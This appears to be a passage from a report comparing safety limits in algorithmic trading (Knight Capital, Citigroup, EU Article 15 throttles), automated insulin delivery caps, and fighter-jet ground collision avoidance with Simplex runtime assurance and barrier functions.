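Some traders argue for counting filled orders because some trading strategies cancel most of the orders they send. If exchanges fill only 5% of a firm's orders, counting every order in full overstates the firm's exposure by a factor of 20. The SEC therefore allows brokers to discount open orders according to how likely they are to be filled, provided that they keep checking their model's accuracy.

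This compromise can fail because a faulty program may not have the usual fill rate. A firm that counts open orders at 5% of their value can have $2 billion of them under a $100 million limit, and exchanges could fill them all at once. The SEC's figures of roughly 4 million orders and 4 million trades suggest that exchanges filled a large share of Power Peg's orders. A second, higher limit on the undiscounted total would cover this case and still allow most normal trading.

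### The European limit on repetition

EU Regulation 2017/589, which covers algorithmic trading, goes further than the US rule by limiting repetition itself. Article 15, *Pre-trade controls on order entry*, requires firms to count every order toward their limits as soon as it is sent. It also requires "repeated automated execution throttles", which control how many times a trading strategy is applied. After a set number of repeated executions, the throttle must disable the trading system until a designated member of staff re-enables it.

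Despite its name, this throttle is a count limit with a human reset, not a rate limit. The reset is better than the one in the original MCAS, where a pilot's normal reaction to the fault allowed the next activation. But Article 15 does not specify the limit or what the staff member must check before re-enabling the system. Someone who re-enables it without finding the fault could allow the full number of executions again.

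Article 15 also requires firms to set limits on market and credit risk that take account of their capital, and to adjust those limits as prices and liquidity change. Such limits are closer to a margin-based limit than a fixed sum would be. A firm that accounts for half the trading in a stock may find it hard to sell its shares without moving the price, so it has less room to recover than it would with a position of the same dollar value in a busier stock.

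Other articles of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016) address further weaknesses at Knight. Before a firm starts using a trading algorithm, it must limit the number of stocks, orders and venues involved and the positions the strategy can build up, and these limits should be cautious. Knight introduced its code gradually, one group of servers at a time, but that did not limit how much each server could trade. Firms must also test their systems and controls every year at twice their highest recent volume, which might have exposed the delays in PMON. They must also be able to cancel all their unfilled orders at once, although this would not have undone the trades Knight had already made.

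The UK kept these rules when it left the EU. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) includes its version of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) in its handbook. Article 15 of that version contains the same throttle, and its current wording dates from January 2021. An October 2025 update changed the rules on annual self-assessment but not Article 15.

In its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) expects firms to have the throttle for every financial instrument they trade by algorithm. A firm may leave it out if its strategies do not involve pre-set repeated execution, or if other controls achieve the same goal, but it must justify this in its annual self-assessment. The first exception seems risky. Knight never meant Power Peg to repeat its orders without end, and a firm that considers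 only how its software is supposed to behave could decide that it needs no throttle.

### When each limit would have stopped Knight

The SEC's order does not give minute-by-minute figures, so the table gives rough estimates based on averages. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $148 million a minute, and SMARS traded about 700 shares a second for each parent order. The table assumes that these rates were constant and that each trade came from one child order. The $100 million, $1 billion and 10,000-order limits are illustrative, because neither rule sets a number and Knight had no firm-wide threshold connected to its orders.

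| Limit | Time until it acts | Unwanted positions by then |
|---|---|---|
| Child orders may not exceed the parent order | About 1 second for a 700-share order | Almost none |
| Knight's $2 million account limit, if connected to its orders | Less than 1 second | $2 million |
| EU throttle at 10,000 child orders | About 7 seconds | About $17 million |
| US firm-wide threshold of $100 million | About 40 seconds | $100 million |
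| US firm-wide threshold of $1 billion | About 7 minutes | $1 billion |
| EU throttle at 10,000 parent orders | Never | $6.65 billion |

The actual rate was probably lower at first, when only one server was faulty, and higher after the failed repair. If it began at an eighth of the average, Knight would still have reached the $2 million limit within seven seconds and the $100 million threshold within about five and a half minutes. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions. If it had stopped at $100 million, it would have lost about $7 million at the same percentage, probably less because smaller trades move prices less.

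The last row shows how much the result depends on the unit counted. Article 15 refers to the number of times a strategy "has been applied", and a firm might count each customer order as one application. Knight's count would then have reached only 212, too low to trigger the throttle.

Automatic limits can also stop legitimate trading. Knight accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, so a false alarm that stopped the whole firm would have affected many customers. The 33 Account held several kinds of positions, and a strict $2 million limit on it might have stopped trading on ordinary days. But Knight could have set the limit to stop only SMARS, the router that handled about 1% of US trading. Stopping a router is also safer than stopping an aircraft's flight controls. The firm would still need a plan for selling whatever it had bought, but the position would stop growing.

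### Citigroup in 2022: a total that a trader could approve

Ten years after Knight's loss, a large bank still had gaps in its limits on totals. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a $444 billion basket of orders in 349 stocks. The trader checked the total in another field, but because a data feed was missing, the system had multiplied the 58 million by −1 instead of by the price. The field showed minus 58 million, which the trader took as the expected figure.

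Citigroup had a hard limit of $2 billion on each stock in a basket. With 349 stocks, that limit alone would have allowed a basket of up to $698 billion. The London desk had no hard limit on the whole basket, although the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) says the equivalent desk in New York had had one since May 2013.

London did have a soft threshold of $100 million for the whole basket, but because of the missing data, it produced only a message that the system could not find the total. That message was at the bottom of a list of 711 warnings, and the trader could see only 18 of them without scrolling. The trader overrode all the warnings that could be overridden. Hard limits stopped $248 billion of the orders. A second window then showed the correct remaining total, about $196 billion, but the trader clicked "OK".

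The system blocked a few more orders and passed the remaining $189 billion of orders to an algorithm that split them into child orders to sell over the rest of the day. This was meant to get a good average price, but it also worked as a rate limit. Further controls suspended orders worth $163 billion while the algorithm was running. One of them suspended trading in a stock after its price had moved by 15%. Staff had raised that figure from 5% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since.

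The people monitoring the trades did not stop them. A staff member covering for an absent team did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. Another team's software filtered out most of the relevant alerts, and that team first emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trading had ended. The trader noticed an unexpected position on a risk screen and cancelled the orders about 14 minutes after placing them. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of the amount sent to the algorithm. It lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of about £61.6 million.

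Citigroup later cut the limit on each stock to $250 million. That limit alone would still allow a basket of 349 stocks worth $87 billion, so it does not replace a limit on the total. The PRA also found that equity derivatives traders had changed the setting for one maximum-value limit 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval.

ESMA's 2026 guidance is stricter about overrides. Traders must not be able to bypass a hard limit themselves, either by changing it or by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. For soft thresholds, ESMA recommends requiring traders to take an active step to continue, such as retyping the order details. That would be harder to click through than Citigroup's list of warnings, but a trader who has misunderstood a field may repeat the mistake. Asking the trader to type the basket's total value would be a better test, because someone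 who expected to sell $58 million would have to enter $196 billion.

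## Automated insulin delivery: a cap on doses still acting in the body

An automated insulin delivery system measures a person's glucose every few minutes and adjusts an insulin pump to keep glucose in a safe range. Most users have type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood. *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise* (Moser, Zaharieva and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of 800,000 users worldwide. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, which can lead to seizures, coma and death.

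Automated insulin delivery systems limit the insulin that is still acting in the body. Insulin wears off by itself, unlike Knight Capital's unwanted shares, which stayed on its books until it sold them. A permanent cap on the total delivered would be useless, because someone who needs one unit an hour would use up a three-unit cap in three hours.

### Why small doses build up

A sensor under the skin estimates glucose, an algorithm calculates how much insulin to give, and a pump delivers it. In the reference design of OpenAPS, an open-source system that people build from existing pumps and sensors, these steps repeat every five minutes. Pumps deliver basal insulin continuously at a low rate and a bolus as a single dose, usually for a meal or a high glucose reading.

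Even fast-acting insulin takes more than an hour to reach its peak effect, so the loop runs at least 12 times before the first dose peaks. An algorithm that used only the current reading would keep adding insulin for high blood sugar that earlier doses were already going to correct, which engineers call insulin stacking. Bertachi, Biagi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints* that nobody can remove insulin from the body. Stopping the pump therefore doesn't end the harm, and the person can only eat carbohydrates and wait.

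### Insulin on board

Insulin on board is the sum of past doses, each weighted by the fraction still active. If the pump gave a dose *d*ᵢ at time *t*ᵢ, and *f*(*a*) is the fraction of a dose that remains active at age *a*, then at time *t*

insulin on board = Σ *d*ᵢ × *f*(*t* − *t*ᵢ).

A cap refuses any dose that would take this sum over a maximum.

Suppose a sensor reads falsely high, and a simple algorithm responds with 0.3 units of insulin every five minutes on top of the person's normal basal insulin. The active amount of each dose falls linearly to zero over four hours. With a cap of 3 active units, the system gives 11 doses. When the twelfth is due, 55 minutes after the first, about 2.9 units are still active. Another 0.3 would bring the total to about 3.2, so the system withholds the dose. These round numbers are for illustration, not dosing guidance.

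| Time since first dose | Given without a cap | Still active without a cap | Given with a 3-unit cap | Still active with a 3-unit cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | 3.3 units | 3.0 units | 3.3 units | 3.0 units |
| 1 hour 55 minutes | 7.2 units | 5.5 units | 4.2 units | 2.9 units |
| 3 hours 55 minutes | 14.4 units | 7.4 units | 6.9 units | 2.9 units |

The refusal lasts only fifteen minutes, until enough insulin has worn off for another dose. After that, the cap allows a dose every 10 to 20 minutes. Without a cap, the active amount levels off at about 7.4 units, because at that level new doses only replace what has worn off. A rate limit therefore bounds the amount of active insulin, whereas it only slows the growth of a total of payments.

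Insulin wears off at a rate that changes over time. In the model that Bertachi and colleagues use, about 82% of a dose is still active after one hour, 54% after two and 18% after four. A system that assumed a steady decline to zero over four hours would calculate 75%, 50% and 0%, so it would undercount the insulin still active and allow too much more.

Most algorithms would also repeat doses less blindly than the one in the example. OpenAPS forecasts where glucose will end up by subtracting the expected effect of the insulin on board from the current reading. If one unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, the sensor reads 240 and the target is 120, the forecast reaches the target at 3 units and the algorithm stops adding insulin. But a stuck sensor makes this limit less reliable. More advanced versions of OpenAPS compare the expected fall in glucose with the fall the sensor shows. If the sensor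 shows no fall, the algorithm raises its forecast and gives more insulin. A fixed cap still limits the insulin on board in this case because it does not depend on the sensor reading.

Sensors sometimes read falsely high. In July 2024 Abbott recalled three lots of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensor for this fault. The FDA, the US medical regulator, put the recall in its most serious class and listed two injuries and no deaths (*Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall*). Many people use such readings to choose their own doses, so the injuries may not have involved an automated pump. The painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol) can also raise some sensors' readings, according to *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*, a 2026 review.

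### What the sum includes

Systems that display "insulin on board" differ in which insulin they count. As Moser and colleagues describe, Tandem's Control-IQ counts every bolus and any basal insulin above or below the programmed rate. Medtronic's MiniMed 780G leaves out basal insulin, including any its algorithm adds, and uses the resulting figure to calculate corrections.

OpenAPS's designers faced a similar gap, because most pumps' dose calculators count only boluses. Suppose the automated system has already added 2 units by raising the basal rate. The person's glucose is 200 mg/dL, the target is 120, and each unit lowers glucose by 40, so those 2 units are enough. But if the person uses the pump's calculator, it counts no insulin on board (IOB) and recommends 2 more. OpenAPS therefore has a "maximum IOB" setting, which limits how much active insulin the system may add through basal changes,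 beyond the person's own boluses. At the default of zero, the system can withhold insulin when it predicts a low and later make up what it withheld, but it cannot add insulin to correct a high.

The total insulin still acting in the body falls only as time passes. OpenAPS recalculates this total from the pump's dose history, so restarting the controller should not reset it to zero. But if someone injects insulin with a pen and does not record it, the total will omit that dose and the system will allow that much more insulin.

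### Commands that expire

The original OpenAPS algorithm, oref0, cannot give boluses. Instead, it sets a temporary basal rate, which replaces the preset rate for a limited time. Insulin pumps limit the size of each bolus, a single-action check, but generally have no effective limit on how often they give one, so a fault that repeated a bolus command could deliver a lethal amount. Repeating a temporary basal command leaves the rate unchanged and only makes it last slightly longer. In the original MCAS, by contrast, repeated commands added up.

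Temporary rates in oref0 normally last 30 minutes, and LoopKit's documentation gives the same figure for the open-source system Loop. If the controller crashes or loses contact with the pump, the pump finishes the current temporary rate and returns to its preset basal rate, which the person and their doctors chose for ordinary pump use. This fallback needs no message from the failed controller. It also needs no monitor to decide when to take over, whereas the verified backup controllers used in some aircraft do.

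OpenAPS also limits how high the temporary rate can go. The limit is the lowest of the pump's maximum, three times the day's highest scheduled basal rate, and four times the current scheduled rate. For a person with a constant preset rate of 1 unit an hour, the limit is 3 units an hour or less. If the controller fails just after setting that rate, the pump gives at most 1 extra unit before it reverts. If faulty software keeps renewing the command indefinitely and ignores the cap on insulin on board, the extra active insulin builds up to about 4 units, assuming the straight-line fade.

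The designers chose the rate limit so that a person could always counteract excess insulin by eating fast-acting carbohydrates. Recovery therefore depends mostly on the person rather than the machine, which is reasonable for somebody who is awake with food at hand, but much less so for somebody asleep.

A later version, oref1, does give small boluses, because basal changes are too slow for meals. Before each bolus, it sets the basal rate to zero for long enough that glucose should return to a safe range even if the body stops absorbing the meal. If the system then loses contact with the pump, the pump keeps withholding insulin. The system is designed never to give more insulin than it can offset by withholding basal insulin later, which makes this a margin-based limit.

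Because boluses add up, oref1 must also avoid acting on an outdated count. It reads the pump's history, and immediately before dosing it checks the reservoir level and whether a bolus is already running. Each bolus is at most a third of the insulin oref1 calculates the person needs, so two controllers acting at the same moment give at most two-thirds of that amount. This protection is cruder than the shared record that Zhou and Zhang propose for AI agents, but it works even when the controllers exchange no information. AndroidAPS's *Key AAPS features* describes a related system that allows half the required insulin per dose and also limits each dose to the amount remaining under its cap on insulin on board.

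### When the preset rate is unsafe

Returning to the preset rate is safe only if that rate is set correctly. *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies* (2025) warns that a badly set rate can leave a person with lasting high or low glucose after the automation fails. Automation may make such an error harder to notice because it corrects for the wrong rate while it is running.

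A basal rate that is usually correct can also be wrong at a particular time. After a large dose, even normal basal insulin may be too much, so oref1 first sets the rate to zero. Exercise often lowers glucose too, so Moser and colleagues recommend raising the system's glucose target one to two hours before activity likely to have this effect, and accept that some people will need to suspend delivery. If the pump returns to its usual rate while the person is on a long run, it delivers insulin they may have meant to avoid.

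They also suggest taking a tiny manual bolus of 0.05 units just before exercise to prevent Control-IQ from giving an automatic correction for 60 minutes. This works because the system gives at most one automatic correction an hour and none within an hour of any other bolus.

Sometimes the pump itself stops, and the person gets no insulin at all. In 2024, a fault made Tandem's t:connect phone app crash and relaunch repeatedly, and the repeated Bluetooth connections drained the pump's battery. At least 224 people reported complications, according to Popular Science's *FDA issues recall for diabetes app after over 200 reported injuries*. The FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* notes that some users still had the problem after a first update. Each connection was harmless on its own, but together they used up the battery charge that the fallback depended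 on. A cap on insulin on board could not have helped, because it does not count battery charge.

Even so, the preset rate is often the best option available. In February 2025, Tandem found that new pump software could misread glucose trends across gaps in the sensor data and give too much or too little insulin. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) covers 63 units. Tandem told users to turn off the automation and let the pump run on their programmed settings.

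### Trials of whole systems

Randomised trials have found that automated delivery improves glucose control. CREATE, published in 2022, tested a modified version of AndroidAPS with a standard OpenAPS algorithm in 48 children and 49 adults with type 1 diabetes. It assigned 44 people to the automated system and 53 to a pump and sensor without automation. Over 24 weeks, the share of time that glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61.2% to 71.2% in the automated group and fell from 57.7% to 54.5% in the control group. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 18.8). Neither group had any severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids caused by too little insulin.

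The absence of severe events is weak evidence of safety, because CREATE's automated group included only 44 people followed for 24 weeks, or about 20 patient-years. A larger trial, *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*, published in December 2025, found 1.82 severe hypoglycaemic events per 100 patient-years with Medtronic's automated systems. At that rate, a group the size of CREATE's would have about 0.4 events on average, so having none is unsurprising.

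The 2025 trial randomly assigned 252 people aged 2 to 80 to automated insulin delivery or injections for six months. Among those whose glucose had been well controlled, the automated group spent 4.8 percentage points less time below 70 mg/dL than the injection group. Among the others, automation lowered HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over about three months, by 0.7 percentage points more than injections did.

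The evidence on rare harms is less certain. A 2025 meta-analysis, *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents*, estimated that the risk of severe hypoglycaemia was 1.70 times that in the control groups, but the confidence interval ran from 0.63 to 4.60, so automated delivery could lower the risk or raise it considerably. The rate ratio for ketoacidosis was 2.24 (confidence interval 1.13 to 4.42), based on eight cases, seven of them in the automated groups. An upper limit on insulin does not prevent ketoacidosis, and a limit set too low could contribute to it.

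The same is true of a sensor that reads falsely low, because the algorithm then withholds insulin. In late 2025 the FDA linked such a fault in Abbott sensors to at least seven deaths and more than 700 serious injuries worldwide, according to HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths*.

### Tests of the cap itself

None of these trials shows how much the cap contributed, because the control groups had no automated dosing for it to limit. Bertachi and colleagues isolated the cap's effect by simulating the same controller with and without one. The simulation covered a group of adults with type 1 diabetes over 14 days, with three meals a day, carbohydrate-counting errors of up to 15%, and varying insulin sensitivity.

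| Cap on insulin on board | Daytime hypoglycaemic episodes | Night-time episodes | Median daytime glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 112 | 11 | 117 mg/dL |
| Fixed | 4 | 4 | 136 mg/dL |
| Varies with the basal rate | 4 | 0 | 143 mg/dL |
| Varies with the basal rate and after meals | 3 | 0 | 140 mg/dL |

The last three episodes came from meal boluses, not from insulin the controller added later. The uncapped controller already reduced its doses as its estimate of insulin in the blood rose, so the cap prevented many episodes that this feedback did not.

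These results come from simulated patients. A less aggressive controller would probably have caused fewer episodes without a cap, which would make the cap look less valuable. The scenarios tested overreaction to meals but not a sensor stuck at a high reading, so the case for a cap against that fault rests mainly on the arithmetic.

### The cost of a cap that is too low

A cap has to allow enough insulin to treat a real high, but the same amount can be dangerous if the high is false. With the earlier figures, a person whose glucose is 240 mg/dL needs 3 units to come down to 120. If the sensor reads 240 but the true value is 120, those 3 units would in theory take it to zero, so the person would have to eat long before then. To keep this person from falling below 70 without food, the cap could be at most 1.25 units, which would lower a real high by only 50 mg/dL.

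In Bertachi and colleagues' simulation, the cap that adjusted after meals had a modest downside. It raised median daytime glucose by 23 mg/dL and reduced time between 70 and 140 mg/dL from about 72% to 57%, but time between 70 and 180 mg/dL stayed at about 91% to 92%.

Illness, puberty and high-fat meals can raise insulin needs well above usual. *Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm* describes how built-in limits then leave glucose high, so users give themselves extra doses and risk overcorrecting. A strict cap can therefore shift the danger of overdosing from the algorithm to the user, whose own doses the cap may not restrict.

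Medtronic's older 670G also has a time limit, leaving automatic mode after four hours of delivering insulin at its maximum and another 90 minutes at a "safe basal" rate. In *Fast Acting Insulin Aspart Compared with Insulin Aspart in the Medtronic 670G*, this happened 194 times, about 16% of all exits from automatic mode. A stuck sensor would cause long delivery at the maximum, so handing control back to the person is sensible. But real, persistent high glucose causes it too, and the person then loses the automation when glucose is hardest to control.

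The cap can instead vary with the glucose reading. *Zone-MPC Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm Tuned for Pregnancy* sets the allowed insulin on board to the amount needed to bring the current reading down to the target. This allows the insulin needed to correct a real high, but a falsely high reading raises both the dose and the limit. With the figures above, a reading of 240 allows 3 units and a reading of 360 allows 6, whatever the true glucose is.

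Bertachi and colleagues also use the sensor to adjust the cap, but more cautiously. If glucose is still high some time after a meal, the system raises the cap to the current amount of insulin on board, at most once per meal. A false reading can therefore delay the fall in insulin on board but cannot keep raising the cap.

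## Automatic ground collision avoidance: handing over before recovery is impossible

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground, steers it clear and returns control to the pilot. Unlike the caps on trading and insulin, Auto GCAS doesn't use a running total. A pilot may make any number of control inputs, and the system acts only when the aircraft has almost no room left to recover. This makes it a margin-based limit, and the theory behind it gives the conditions that guarantee such a limit holds.

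Lockheed Martin developed the system with the US Air Force's research laboratory and NASA, and Air Force F-16s have used it since late 2014. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, 75% of F-16 pilot deaths result from flying into the ground, typically in an undamaged aircraft. Pilots can become distracted or disoriented, and hard turns can make them pass out.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016. A student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, radioed three times for the student to recover. During the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up. The aircraft came out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

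By April 2022, the Air Force had credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022). Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots in the 12 F-16s, and the F-22 has one seat, so the total is 16 pilots in 15 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, which is probably an earlier figure.

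### When it takes over and what it does

Auto GCAS consists of a monitor and an avoidance controller, as the FAA VAIL Project explains. The monitor predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery manoeuvre began now, and compares it with a stored map of ground elevations. Because the monitor checks this path rather than extending the aircraft's current one, the system does not act when an aircraft is in a steep dive at 30,000 feet and can still pull out with plenty of room.

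Auto GCAS takes over when the predicted recovery path enters a safety buffer above the terrain. It rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5g, and releases control as soon as it calculates that the aircraft will clear the ground. If the pilot is still unconscious and the aircraft dives again, the system can presumably repeat the manoeuvre. But it cannot land the aircraft, so it can protect the pilot only until the fuel runs out.

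The F-16 always uses the same manoeuvre. Engineers could verify it in advance, it needs little computing power, and pilots recognise it from training. But a turn might sometimes avoid a hill when a pull-up cannot, so some designs for small drones and less agile aircraft choose among three or more manoeuvres. A common approach is to wait until only one would still work, then use it.

The timing depends on how well the system predicts the manoeuvre. Engineers build the prediction model from recorded flights or simulator runs. If the model overestimates how sharply the aircraft can pull up, the system acts too late, and if it underestimates it, the system takes over while the pilot still has time to act.

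### Why avoiding interference ranked above preventing crashes

The designers had three main requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Putting collision prevention last makes sense because pilots can switch the system off. In a psychological study during its development, one pilot said that a single false activation would probably make pilots do so.

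The Air Force Research Laboratory says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes into terrain. Suppose a more cautious version could prevent all of them but took control more often when it didn't need to. It would save fewer pilots than the current version if pilots had switched it off in more than 2% of the cases where they needed it.

To avoid interfering, the system has to act later than an alert pilot would. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. Engineers measured the time available, meaning how much longer the recovery could be delayed before the aircraft would just scrape the ground. They used the pilots' choices and ratings to set a threshold of 1.5 seconds. If the system acts when less time than this remains, it does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot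 would already have pulled up. In the 2016 dive, the aircraft fell at an average of at least 900 feet per second, so 1.5 seconds corresponded to about 1,350 feet.

The "do no harm" rules prevent the system from acting during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. If it acted on faulty navigation data, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Like the redesigned MCAS, Auto GCAS stops operating when it detects unreliable data. This is reasonable while the pilot is alert, but it leaves an unconscious pilot with no protection.

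Pilots also wanted the final say. *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems*, from the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR, reports that a test team at first let pilots override the system at any time, but changed its mind after extensive testing. Mark Skoog, who worked on the tests, said that a 0.3-second override could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude. The operational system has an override, which a pilot needs if the system makes a mistake. But because the system acts so late, even a brief push on the stick in the wrong direction could use up the remaining margin.

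### Lui Sha's Simplex architecture

Auto GCAS is an example of the Simplex architecture, a form of runtime assurance associated with the computer scientist Lui Sha. Simplex is meant for systems that depend on a component nobody can prove safe. This untrusted controller does the normal work, a simpler trusted backup can keep the system safe, and a monitor switches control between them. In Auto GCAS, the pilot is the untrusted controller and the automatic pull-up is the backup.

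*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of a patient who presses a button for more morphine after surgery. The pump must be safe even though nobody can verify the patient's decisions. Another example is the Boeing 777, which has complex software for normal flight and a simpler secondary controller based on the older 747's. The normal software should keep the aircraft in conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

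In Sha's solution, the monitor checks whether the backup could still recover from the state that a command would lead to. If so, the monitor allows the command, even if it is a bad one. The monitor therefore does not need to judge whether the command is good, which is often impossible.

A state is recoverable if the backup, starting from there, can keep the system safe from then on. A system can be undamaged and still be in an unrecoverable state. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but which no controller can stop in time. Under the switching rule, the untrusted controller keeps control only while every state the system could reach before the next check is recoverable.

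Suppose the system starts in a recoverable state. If a proposed action passes the check, the system will still be in a recoverable state at the next check. If the action fails the check, the backup takes over while recovery is still possible and keeps the system in recoverable states. The same reasoning applies at every later check, so the system never leaves the recoverable states.

The switching rule keeps the system within the recoverable states however many actions the untrusted controller takes, whether or not their effects compound, and whether the controller is careless or malicious. Under the earlier formula, *e* × *r* × *T*, more actions meant more possible harm. The switching rule also has no count to reset. When the backup returns control, the untrusted controller gets only as much freedom as the system's current state allows.

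The rule limits which states the system can reach but not how much it does in total, so it lets a pilot dive and climb any number of times. Designers can also limit total consumption by including it in the state. Hobbs and colleagues do this for a spacecraft that must keep its distance from another and must not run out of fuel. A cumulative spending cap is a special case in which the state is the amount spent, every total up to the cap is recoverable, and the backup stops spending.

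The rule does not protect against harms that the state leaves out. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, simulated a car that had to pass checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within a fuel budget. They then made its planner issue faulty commands, which could be safe as driving but still use up the budget. A Simplex monitor that checked only for driving hazards, such as collisions, detected none of these faults in 108 runs. The car completed its mission in about 44% of runs, the same as with no monitor. With a monitor that also predicted whether the car could still complete its mission, success rose to 73%.

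### A braking example

Suppose a car is driving toward a wall at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Its backup needs half a second to act and then brakes at 5 m/s². The distance it needs to stop is

20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres.

The backup must therefore take over when the car is 50 metres from the wall. Because the monitor checks only at intervals, it may have to act slightly earlier. If it checks every 0.1 seconds, the car travels 2 metres between checks. If the untrusted controller can also accelerate at 3 m/s² in that interval, the monitor must hand over control at any check where the car is less than about 53.4 metres away.

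The required distance depends strongly on the car's speed and brakes.

| Speed | Braking | Distance at which the backup must take over |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 5 m/s² | 15 metres |
| 20 m/s | 5 m/s² | 50 metres |
| 30 m/s | 5 m/s² | 105 metres |
| 20 m/s | 2.5 m/s², as on a slippery road | 90 metres |

The same rule prevents harm from many small steps. Suppose the controller keeps moving the car forward by 10 centimetres at 0.2 m/s. Every move would pass a single-action check, but the car would eventually reach the wall. At that speed the backup needs 10.4 centimetres to stop the car, so the monitor intervenes before the car gets any closer to the wall than that, regardless of how many moves came before.

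### Barrier functions

A Simplex monitor switches abruptly from one controller to the other. A gentler method changes the untrusted controller's command only as much as safety requires. It uses a function *h* of the system's state that is positive inside a set of recoverable states, zero at the edge and negative outside. A filter permits only actions for which

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α*(*h*).

Here d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which *h* changes under the proposed action. The function *α* is zero when *h* is zero and increases with *h*. The system may therefore approach the edge quickly while far away, but must slow its approach as it gets closer. At the edge, *h* must not fall further. The filter chooses the permitted action closest to the one the controller requested. If at least one permitted action is always available, *h* is called a control barrier function.

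For the car, *h* can be the distance that would remain after full braking. If we ignore the half-second delay, *h* = *d* − *v*²/10, where *d* is the distance to the wall in metres and *v* is the speed in m/s. If *α*(*h*) is *h* per second, the filter has the following effect on a car travelling at 20 m/s.

| Distance to the wall | *h* | What the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 80 metres | 40 metres | Acceleration of up to 5 m/s² |
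| 60 metres | 20 metres | Constant speed, but no acceleration |
| 50 metres | 10 metres | Braking at 2.5 m/s² or harder |
| 40 metres | 0 | Braking at 5 m/s² |

With an abrupt switch, the car could continue at 20 m/s until it was 40 metres away and would then brake as hard as it could. The barrier function makes it slow down earlier and more smoothly. Designers can make the filter act later by choosing a different *α*, but it then intervenes more abruptly.

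Barrier functions and the Simplex switch can also work together. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* (Yang, Islam and colleagues) uses a similar function to identify the states from which a backup can recover, and the monitor switches to it before the system leaves those states.

### Black-Box Simplex

The original Simplex design does not require anyone to know how the untrusted controller works, but it does require proof that the backup is safe. Such a proof can be very difficult for a complex system. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement by checking each of the backup's plans while the system is running. Each step works as follows:

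1. The untrusted controller proposes an action.
2. The backup controller adds a series of further actions. These should bring the system to a condition that it can safely stay in, such as a parked car or a group of aircraft flying in circles that do not cross.
3. The monitor simulates the whole plan. If the plan is safe, the monitor stores it and carries out its first action.
4. If the plan is unsafe or the simulation takes too long, the monitor rejects it and carries out the next action from the last plan it stored.

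As long as the system starts with a safe plan, it always has a safe plan to fall back on. Either controller can be a neural network that sometimes produces dangerous commands. If both fail at once, the system follows the stored plan to the end. The proof uses the same step-by-step reasoning as before, but with a checked plan passed from each step to the next.

The researchers tested the design in a simulation in which 15 F-16s flew toward one another from the edge of a circle. Neural networks meant to prevent collisions let two aircraft collide. With Black-Box Simplex, the aircraft stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart, just above the required 1,500. A real aircraft would not follow the simulation to within half a foot, but the required distance was three times the 500 feet that the researchers cite as the threshold for a near collision.

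The design also interfered less. In a test with four aircraft, the neural networks alone kept them at least 5,342 feet apart. Under Black-Box Simplex, the aircraft came within 1,600 feet because the monitor let them fly more directly to their destinations.

### A test on a delivery robot

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested Simplex on a real wheeled robot designed for tasks such as delivering parcels. The robot had to stay within 1 metre of its planned path. Its untrusted controller was a machine learning model trained by imitation, and two versions of a simple path-following program served as backups.

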